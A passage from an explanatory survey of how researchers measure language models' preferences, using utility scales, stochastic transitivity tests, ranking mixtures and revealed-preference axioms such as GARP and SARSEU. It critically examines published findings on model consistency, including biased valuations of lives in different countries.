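Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and receiving $10 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the chance of choosing the kayak is Φ(1), or about 84%, which is about 17 answers out of 20. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the chance would be Φ(0.5), or 69%. Fitting the scale means finding the means and standard deviations that best match the observed answers.

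The other common choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each item a score θ and uses a slightly different S-shaped curve:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ(x) − θ(y)]))

In this model and the standard Thurstonian one, the same curve applies to every pair, so the choice rate depends only on the gap between two scores (*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, 2020). Mazeika's version is more flexible because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies Mazeika's method to a list of 500 concepts but fixes every standard deviation at 1. Whether the noise can differ determines which tests a single ranking has to pass.

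### What the scales predicted

Mazeika and colleagues tested each scale on choices they had not used to fit it, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeats the procedure with other outcomes and holds out 5% of the pairs for this test.) Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences less often formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them.

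This is strong evidence of a ranking, but the outcomes make the test fairly easy. Preference cycles mostly arise among options of similar value, and few triples picked at random from a list that includes an asteroid impact, a horse and $500,000 are similar in value.

The researchers also trained *linear probes* to predict an outcome's mean and standard deviation. Each probe is a weighted sum of the internal activations a model produces when it reads the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted scale did. The activations therefore contain information about how the model will choose, although this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it chooses.

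Another test asked models open questions, such as which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. Even 36.6% is well above chance if there are more than a few options, but an agent that always maximised its fitted utility would score 100%.

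The rankings of larger models also resemble each other, perhaps because the models learned from much of the same text. Some contain disturbing valuations of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o treats about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, modest gaps in utility become large ratios. If two countries have the same a, a gap of 2.3a between their curves means a ratio of 10, and a gap of 4.6a means a ratio of 100.

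Question format contributes to such results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to rate the value of lives in different countries. The ratings again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced a preference, but they were more even on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

Training can also change a model's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it still named its highest-utility option 30% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

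### The lottery test

None of these results bears on the expected-utility form, because testing it requires lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues therefore compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes.

They first fitted utilities to sure outcomes. For example, a model might have a utility of −1 for $0 and 1 for $100. They then had the model compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, with other options, and fitted utilities to the lotteries in the same way. If the fitted utility of this lottery were −0.2, it would differ by 0.2 from the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The model's error is the average size of this difference over all the lotteries, and larger models had smaller errors.

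A second set of lotteries, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", had no stated probabilities. The utility of this option should equal the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is. The error again fell as models became more capable, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68.

This version is harder to interpret because the average depends on the probabilities used. Suppose there are only two possible candidates, with utilities of 0.2 and 1.0. A utility of 0.6 for the party's victory fits even odds, while a utility of 0.4 fits odds of three to one in favour of the first candidate. Any utility between 0.2 and 1.0 fits some set of beliefs, so a match is informative only if the researcher has independent evidence of the model's beliefs.

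In a related experiment, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations can lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. The utility of a starting situation was closer to the value implied by its likely endings in larger models than in smaller ones. The match was much worse when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work lowering the chance of a promotion. They take this as a sign that models value some situations for what they lead to.

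### Choice noise and attitudes to risk

A Thurstonian scale, like the frequency scale in Debreu's theorem, comes from how often a model picks one option over another, so the gaps between options need not match those of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. When the two scales differ, an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly can still fail the lottery test.

Suppose such an agent has von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.7 for $50 and 1 for $100. An even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers a sure $50. Suppose also that, because of noise in its answers, the fitted utility of $50 is 0.5, halfway between those of nothing (0) and $100 (1). The lottery's fitted utility must be lower than that of $50, say 0.36. The average of the fitted utilities of nothing and $100 is 0.5, so the test records an error of 0.14, even though the agent never violates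 the independence axiom.

The test can also pass an agent that violates expected utility. An agent might treat a 50% chance correctly but overweight a 1% chance and underweight a 99% chance. Lotteries at even odds would show no error, and if the test includes many of them, the average error stays low. To detect an Allais-type reversal, a researcher has to ask both the high-odds and the low-odds question and compare the answers. Larger models could therefore have a smaller average error and still all make the Allais choices.

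Larger models could also score better simply because their utilities are easier to estimate. If a small model's answers are mostly noise, the fitted utility of each lottery will be inaccurate, and that utility will differ from the average regardless of the model's attitude to risk.

Very decisive models pose the opposite difficulty. According to *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), a utility derived from choice probabilities is "immaterial" when choices are deterministic. If a model picks $100 over $50 in 20 answers out of 20, and $50 over nothing just as consistently, its choices show how it ranks the three amounts but hardly anything about the relative sizes of the utility gaps between them. The fitted spacing then depends on comparisons with other outcomes that happen to be close in utility, and on the assumption that the noise is bell-shaped. As models become more decisive, their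 choices give better evidence of the ranking but worse evidence of the spacing, which the lottery test relies on.

### What a tie means

Averaging over both option orders also counts a model as evenly split between two options when it always picks the same letter. GPT-4o answered "A" when Mazeika and colleagues offered it $3,000 or a car, and "A" again when they swapped the two. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always picking the same letter when they have to choose. In support, they show that the scale predicts held-out choices much better if it treats this behaviour as an even split.

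That result is good evidence that the two options are close in value for the model, but weaker evidence that the model is indifferent between them in the sense the utility theorems require. An agent that is indifferent between $3,000 and the car must prefer $5,000 to the car if it prefers more money to less. If GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders at $5,000 and at $2,000, it has something more like the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The three amounts in the example are too far apart to show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has such a gap.

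Many models avoid choosing when the format allows it. In *Mind the Gap*, which tested 24 models, "Equal Preference" or "Depends" made up 48.2% to 100% of answers to questions about stated values. Forced choices hide this reluctance, and averaging over the order of the options then records some of it as ties.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting values, also found order effects. In all 17 model configurations eligible for the analysis, an option's position changed how often the model chose it.

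Average agreement can likewise be high even when some preferences reverse between wordings. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and questions, and in the middle of long software-engineering texts. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these variations. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compares six models' answers to 18 difficult choices between values, in Korean and in English. Changing the language reversed the preferred option in 2 to 6 of them, depending on the model. Both findings can be right, because a correlation over 500 outcomes depends mainly on large differences in value and hardly changes if outcomes of similar value swap ranks.

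### A stricter test of a single ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young asked whether any single noisy ranking fits the choices of seven open models. They used four lists of 50 items, each with its own task. Two of the tasks, picking the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life, have correct answers. The other two are picking the funnier joke and choosing which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The car task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's views on self-driving cars.

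Their test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. The condition requires it to pick x over z at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two rates. The *moderate* version requires roughly the smaller rate, 70%. The *weak* version requires only 50%, which is enough to rule out cycles among the model's majority choices.

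The standard Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy the strong version of stochastic transitivity, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes. The utility gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z, so it is at least as large as either. Each model uses the same curve to convert gaps into choice rates for every pair, so a larger gap can't produce a lower choice rate.

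Real answers will sometimes break the condition by chance, so Chawla and colleagues measured how large the violations were. They scored each item by its average win rate against all the others and ordered every triple of items by score. For each triple, they recorded how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell below the larger of the other two win rates, top over middle and middle over bottom. If those two rates are 70% and 80% and the top item beats the bottom one 65% of the time, the shortfall is 0.15. To estimate the average shortfall expected under a single ranking, they fitted the best non-decreasing curve from score gaps to win rates and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

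The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, included a cycle in which it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt wording and option order separately. It ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

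Their conclusion that no single utility can explain the choices, "however noisy", is too strong, because the test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, while Mazeika's scale lets the noise differ between items. Suppose receiving a horse has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because its appeal depends heavily on how the model interprets it. Receiving $20 and receiving $10 have means of 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of only 0.1. The model will then pick the horse over $20 about 60% of the time, $20 over $10 more than 99.9% of the time, and the horse over $10 only 69% of the time. These rates miss the strong condition by 31 percentage points, even though they all come from a single set of noisy utilities.

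Moderate stochastic transitivity would be a fairer test of Mazeika's scale. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a family of models that divide each gap in utility by a distance between the two options. Every model in this family, including Mazeika's scale, satisfies the moderate condition. A cycle like the one from GPT-OSS 20B would still be evidence against the scale, unless it arose by chance in sampling. But the average shortfall combines such cycles with milder failures that are consistent with a single ranking.

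The letters that label the items are another possible source of the excess. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every repetition. If a model tends to choose the letter A, that tendency will favour one item in some pairs but not in others, and analysing each wording and order separately won't remove the effect. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for this problem but did not carry it out.

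### Mixtures of rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and answers from different ones on different occasions. Majority choices can then form a cycle, as with the three groups of writers described earlier. To test the idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each answer, the mixture picks ranking k with probability π(k). It then either tosses a fair coin, with probability α(k), or follows the scores of that ranking:

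P(x over y) = sum over k of π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × Pₖ(x over y) ]

where Pₖ is the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores of ranking k. They report an *effective count* of rankings, which equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. Human answers to the Moral Machine questions, for instance, gave three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective count of about 2.6.

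| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

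† The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Every model's choices require more than one ranking on at least one task. A single ranking is enough in 8 of the 28 cases and nearly enough in a ninth. Each of the two Gemma models requires only one ranking on three of the four tasks. Gemma 4 31B's single Moral Machine ranking places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, much like the most common human ranking. Counts near 5 are less reliable than the others because 5 was the maximum and, in trials on artificial data, the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four or fewer.

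The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. However, Chawla and colleagues did not compare it with a single ranking whose noise differs between items. Cases where the mixture finds only one ranking suggest that this comparison matters. In one such case, Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, the shortfall is about 3 percentage points larger than expected. Something other than multiple rankings must explain the excess, and uneven noise is an obvious candidate.

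A model can also produce several different rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one. Since population is a matter of fact, the most likely explanation is gaps in the model's knowledge.

The same model can rank options quite differently depending on its persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate Thurstonian scales to a model's choices among 6,000 tasks, one for its usual assistant persona and one for each of six others, including an evil persona and a slacker. No two scales correlated above 0.51.

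### Ranking moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided pooling. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. The questions covered seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgment: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In each question, they described violations of two principles, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product, and asked which was morally worse.

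The researchers wrote out all 21 possible pairs of the seven principles at six levels of severity and presented each in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling error. They then applied three tests to every set.

| Test | Requirement | Sets that pass, of 60 | GPT-5.2, of 12 |
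|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | The model follows one ranking at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 | 10 |
| Decisive single ranking | The same, at least 90% of the time | 8 | 6 |
| Mixture of rankings | The 21 probabilities equal a weighted average of rankings | 13 | 5 |

Only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking, so 36 passes can't be luck. But position bias could account for some of them. If the questions always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" will appear to rank them in that sequence, and swapping the options will reverse the ranking. Grok came close to this at one level of severity, where swapping the options moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad and almost reversed the rest of the ranking. Across the five models, swapping the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations,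 in 26 of 30 cases.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. With the averages, four of the five models had a single ranking and passed the mixture test. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people in an earlier study did. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, though none of its 12 sets did.

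Averaging can also leave no consistent ranking even when each set of choices fits one. Suppose a model chooses x over y, y over z and x over z with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking x, y, z, and the second fits y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle because the model now favors x over y, y over z and z over x.

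The averaged rankings may reflect the particular stories more than the principles. In every set, human raters had judged the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation, so a model could rank physical care first just by responding to severity.

### Why the results differ

The gap between Mazeika's cycle rate of under 1% and Wasson's 24 failures out of 60 is smaller than it appears, because each of Wasson's sets contains 35 triples of principles and one cycle is enough to fail the whole set. If every triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of the sets would fail, compared with the 40% that did. The comparison is rough because one odd choice can create several cycles at once. Llama 4's averaged choices, for instance, contain 11 cycles.

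The choices also differ in difficulty. Most of Mazeika's outcomes are far apart in value, whereas the stories within each of Wasson's sets are roughly similar in severity, and many of the people in the Moral Machine questions differ only in age, sex or job. A model can have a firm ranking of disasters, gifts and chores but no firm ranking of moral violations that are about equally bad.

Size also explains part of the difference. The cycle rate below 1% applies to the largest of Mazeika's models, and most of Chawla's models are much smaller. But size doesn't explain all of it, since it takes nearly three rankings to fit the Moral Machine choices of Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model in Chawla's study.

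The sharpest conflict concerns mixtures, which improved Chawla's predictions but failed 47 of Wasson's 60 sets. Any choice rates that Chawla's mixture can produce would pass Wasson's test, so the mixture couldn't reproduce those 47 sets exactly. But Wasson's test is very strict. If every ranking in a mixture puts x above y and y above z, every one of them also puts x above z. More generally, any mixture must satisfy

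P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

A model that makes these three choices 99%, 99% and 97% of the time scores 1.01 and fails, even though it is almost perfectly consistent. Chawla and colleagues required only that a mixture predict better than a single ranking.

They also pooled four wordings and two option orders before fitting the mixture. Pooling can make choices fit a mixture when they otherwise wouldn't, as it did for Gemini. Some of the rankings they recovered may therefore reflect changes in wording or option order rather than varied answers to the same version of the question.

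## Tests for contradictions among choices over state-contingent payoffs

A fitted scale rests on assumptions about noise, so when it predicts badly, the agent's choices may be inconsistent or the assumptions may be wrong. Economists have an older method that needs no fitted scale. They have an agent spend a budget several times at different prices, then check whether its purchases contradict each other.

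### Two rounds of shopping

Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on two assets before a coin toss. One pays on heads and the other on tails. The prices change between rounds.

| Round | Price of $1 on heads | Price of $1 on tails | Purchase | Cost of the other round's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 2 points | $20 on heads, $40 on tails | 80 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 1 point | $40 on heads, $20 on tails | 80 points |

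In round 1, the agent could have bought $40 on heads and $20 on tails and had 20 points left to buy more of both. If it always wants more money, it must strictly prefer what it bought instead. In round 2, it bought $40 on heads and $20 on tails, although it could have repeated its round 1 purchase and had 20 points left. Each purchase would need a higher utility than the other, so no utility function that always increases with money fits both choices. This holds whatever the odds of the coin and whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

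Purchase X is *revealed preferred* to purchase Y if the agent bought X when it could have afforded Y. The preference is strict if buying Y would have left points over. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from X to Y, the agent never bought Y when X would have cost strictly less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires of such data. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the modern statement. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits them all, and also exactly when each purchase k can have a utility Vₖ and a positive number λₖ, the value of one more point, such that for every pair of purchases j and k

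Vⱼ ≤ Vₖ + λₖ × (cost of j at round k's prices − cost of k)

For the two rounds above, this requires V₂ ≤ V₁ − 20λ₁ and V₁ ≤ V₂ − 20λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

Savage's theorem concerns preferences over every possible act, whereas Afriat's needs only the purchases an experimenter has observed. Afriat's theorem also implies that if these purchases fit any utility function under which some small change to a purchase would always be an improvement, they fit a concave one too, so they cannot rule out concave utility.

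### How bad a contradiction is

Almost everyone violates GARP if they make enough choices, so researchers usually report Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index*. To calculate it, they count a purchase as preferred to an alternative only if the alternative would have cost no more than some fraction of the budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. A perfect score is 1, and the example scores 0.8.

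The index can be lenient because breaking one link is enough to break a cycle. If the alternative in round 2 had cost 99 points, the index would be 0.99, even though the agent could still have saved 20 points in round 1. It can also be harsh because the worst cycle determines the score for the whole set of choices, so a score of 0.8 could mean one mistake or a dozen in 25 purchases.

### What expected utility adds

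GARP does not test whether choices fit the odds. An agent that spends all its points on heads at any price passes, because its choices fit a utility function equal to the number of dollars on heads. If the coin is fair and heads costs twice as much as tails, this agent buys an even chance of $50 when it could have had an even chance of $100. No expected-utility function with the stated odds fits that choice. An agent with fixed probability weights also passes, since its weights still give it a single ranking.

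When nobody states the odds, testing expected utility requires checking whether any beliefs about them would fit the agent's choices. Suppose an agent makes these two purchases before learning whether a website is up or down.

| Budget | Price of $1 if up | Price of $1 if down | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 2 points | 1 point | $40 if up, $20 if down |
| 10 points | 1 point | 2 points | $2 if up, $4 if down |

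The choices satisfy GARP because the larger purchase cost far more than the second-round budget. But in the first round the agent could have swapped the two amounts, taking $20 if the site is up and $40 if it is down, for only 80 points. It paid 20 points more to get the larger amount if the site is up, so it must think "up" is more likely, but in the second round it paid 2 points more to get the larger amount if the site is down, which implies the opposite. No single probability fits both purchases, unless a dollar is worth more to the agent in one state than in the other.

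The general version of this test is the *Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility* (SARSEU), which Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The tester lists pairs of purchases of different sizes, chosen so that every state and every round appears as often among the larger purchases as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the tester divides the unit price of the larger purchase by that of the smaller. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1. Here the product is 2 × 2 = 4, so the purchases fail. A finite set of purchases passes for every such list if and only if some beliefs and a concave utility function fit it.

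If the odds are known, the test first divides each price by the probability of its state, and then only the rounds have to balance. This test is much stricter. With a fair coin, each round in the first table fails on its own because the agent bought more of the higher-priced asset.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of human portfolio choices, describes how to extend the cost-efficiency index to expected utility. The extended index measures how far budgets must shrink before an expected-utility function fits the choices. If an agent scored near 1 on the ordinary index but much lower on the extended one, that would suggest it has a stable ranking of payoffs that doesn't take the expected-utility form.

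### GPT-3.5 with 100 points

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the ordinary GARP test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In the risk task, it divided 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid. In other tasks, it divided the points between money today and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. Each task had 25 decisions at randomly generated prices, and they ran each one 100 times at temperature 0. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the US, split across three versions.

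The standard version quoted prices in the form "1 point returns 0.8 dollars". A second version inverted these prices, as in "1.25 points return 1 dollar", without changing what the model could buy. In a third, the model chose from a list of 11 options instead of dividing its points freely. The table shows average cost-efficiency scores, with the human scores from the standard version.

| Task | GPT runs with no violation, of 100 | GPT, standard | People, standard | GPT, prices turned round | GPT, 11 options |
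|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT scored higher than people in the standard version. In the other two, its scores fell sharply, while people's fell less. Each score in the table comes from a single version, so switching to another utility function when the wording changed would not have lowered it. In many runs of the second version, no utility function fitted GPT's choices.

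The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from the standard version suggest a reason. Their formula has a weight on one of the two payoffs and an exponent for the curve of utility. GPT-3.5's weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four tasks, and its exponent was between 0.47 and 0.52. If both were exactly 0.5, it would be the square-root agent from earlier sections, which does best by dividing its points in proportion to the two returns. If the assets return 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point, that agent puts 80 points in the first and 20 in the second. A program that copied the ratio of the two numbers in the question would make the same choices and get a perfect score. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was copying the ratio, but it would explain why the estimates were so similar for choices about risk, time, sharing money and food.

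GPT-3.5 is now very old, but newer models show a similar split between content and presentation. Buchanan and Foster ran six checks on models' choices between portfolios, including whether the choices were transitive, whether the models preferred better portfolios, and whether adding a third option changed the relative odds of choosing the first two. The models behaved "like textbook rational agents" about returns and risk, but features with no economic meaning still affected their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the results of revealed-preference tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

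### Who else would pass

Passing a test is weak evidence if almost anyone would pass it. In the two-round example, the agent contradicts itself only if it spends less than a third of its points on heads in round 1 and more than two thirds in round 2. An agent that divided its points at random would do that one time in nine, so it would pass 89% of the time.

More budgets make the test harder to pass. Chen and colleagues simulated agents choosing at random on their 25 budgets, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. People often fail long tests too. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 purchases. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average cost-efficiency score was 0.870.

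Even after random choice is ruled out, an agent may be passing the test by following a rigid rule. An agent that always puts 50 points in each asset never contradicts itself, because a logarithmic utility function fits its choices at any prices. An agent that always buys equal payoffs in both states never contradicts itself either, because it acts as if only the smaller payoff mattered. If a fair coin decides the state, both agents also pass the stricter test for expected utility, no matter how many budgets are added.

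Chen and colleagues tried to exclude such rules by checking that GPT bought relatively less of an asset when its relative price rose. In the risk task the correlation was −0.98, where −1 is a perfect response. This rules out always choosing equal payoffs. But an agent that always splits its points equally would score exactly −1, since the same 50 points buy fewer dollars when the price goes up. The estimated exponent of about 0.5 is better evidence against equal splitting, which would give an exponent of 0.

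This also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' suggestion that GPT scored low when prices were reversed because it fell back towards an even split, which is common in text about dividing things. If it had always split evenly, it would have scored 1, so it must have been mixing rules or applying one badly.

### Turning the theorems into scores

Andrews, an economist at MIT, argues that developers could use such tests on a much larger scale. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three scores that a computer can calculate from a model's answers without an answer key or human rater. Each score is zero exactly when the answers meet the relevant standard, with one qualification for the second score.

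The first score is the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, that someone could make by betting against a model's stated probabilities. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a website is down and a 50% chance that it is up, someone can place bets that win 5 cents per dollar staked whether the site is up or down.

The second is 1 minus the cost-efficiency index. An exact tie in cost can give an index of 1 even when the choices violate GARP, but Andrews proves that this almost surely does not happen when prices are drawn at random and the model spends its whole budget.

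The third score measures violations of SARSEU. It is 1 minus the largest factor, up to 1, that removes every violation when the larger amount in each comparison is multiplied by it. This score can catch violations that the second misses. For example, the two website purchases above get a perfect 0 on the second score but 0.5 on the third.

Andrews suggests using the scores as penalties in training as well as for evaluation. He would write each problem in several wordings and score all the answers together, so that a model with a different utility function for each wording could fail even if it was consistent within each one. He would keep the model in a single role throughout a test, because different roles, such as a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist, can have different preferences. Roles may also affect consistency itself. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning expert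 roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP. In Chen's experiment, telling GPT to act as a person of a given age, sex, education or ethnicity made no difference.

The paper proposes these methods but doesn't try them. Andrews found existing tests of individual expected-utility axioms on language models, but writes that SARSEU-type tests "appear not to exist". The penalties would also have the weakness just described, because a model could reduce the second and third to zero by always splitting its budget equally. Andrews suggests using the penalties alongside other training signals, partly because a perfectly coherent model can still have terrible beliefs and goals.

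### Measuring closeness to expected utility

A pass-or-fail test is not very informative about an agent that follows expected utility most of the time. Helzner instead estimates a *sensitivity* s, which measures how strongly the agent's choices depend on expected utility. The probability of each choice comes from the same softmax formula that turns logits into answers, but with s times an option's expected utility in place of its logit divided by the temperature. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an agent with s = 0 chooses at random, while an agent with s = 100 picks the better of two options about 73% of the time when their expected utilities differ by 0.01.

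Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. In one task, the models chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among draws from urns that paid $0 to $3, where the contents of some urns were unknown. The models first wrote an assessment of each of 30 claims or gambles, then chose from menus of two to four. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures and estimated how much sensitivity changed per unit of temperature. The brackets give 90% intervals.

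| Model | Insurance claims | Urns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less sensitive as the temperature rose, as expected from added randomness. Claude's results are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper for Claude, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

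High sensitivity in this study is also weak evidence for the expected-utility form. The method infers the model's beliefs from 32 numbers that summarise each written assessment. With only 30 items, as Helzner acknowledges, it can attribute any pattern of beliefs about them to the model. An item's expected utility can therefore be almost any number between 0 and 1, and the method will fit any noisy ranking of the items, apart from the influence of the prior assumptions. The method also cannot separate a dislike of unknown odds from pessimistic beliefs. If the items stated the odds, the method could not fit rankings by varying the beliefs.

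### One dollar value for each flight

A model's answers to one type of question can also contradict its answers to another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. These outcomes are certain, so the study tests whether the same utilities fit answers to different types of question, but not whether those utilities have the expected-utility form.

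Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $380, X is the better deal by $30. The model should then answer that Y's price must fall by $30 when asked what change would make the two equally attractive. If it answers that Y could cost $20 more, its answers to the two types of question favour different flights.

The researchers asked each of six models 300 such questions, 15 times each. The questions were in nine groups, each combining one domain with one description of a person. For each group, the researchers found the dollar values that best fit the average answers. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of listed prices, then the results of 48 direct comparisons between the two types of question.

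| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Clear disagreement | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
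| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Five models failed the test for a single set of values in all nine groups, and Qwen failed it in four. But clear reversals of the preferred offer were uncommon, so the models' rankings were much more stable than their dollar amounts.

Hotels look much worse partly because the fit has fewer values to adjust. Each hotel group has 23 questions about three rooms, so three values must account for all the answers, while each flight group has 38 questions about 19 flights.

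Noise also complicates the comparison between models. Qwen has the fewest clear disagreements but the largest error on hotels. When a model's answers vary a lot between runs, its averages are less certain, so inconsistency is harder to detect. A model with very steady answers can fail the test because of a difference of a few dollars.

The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent. That is reasonable for a $300 flight but less so for an apartment at $2,200 a month, where paying more rent makes each remaining dollar matter more. A failure could therefore come from a utility function in which the value of a dollar changes with spending. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices also depend on how they are asked.

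## Estimates of probability weighting in language models

The ordinary budget test can't detect fixed probability weights, so estimating an agent's weights requires gambles with many different odds. Estimates for language models vary. Some models that reason before answering use the stated odds almost exactly, while several that answer immediately seem to distort them badly or to fit no standard formula.

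### How researchers estimate the weights

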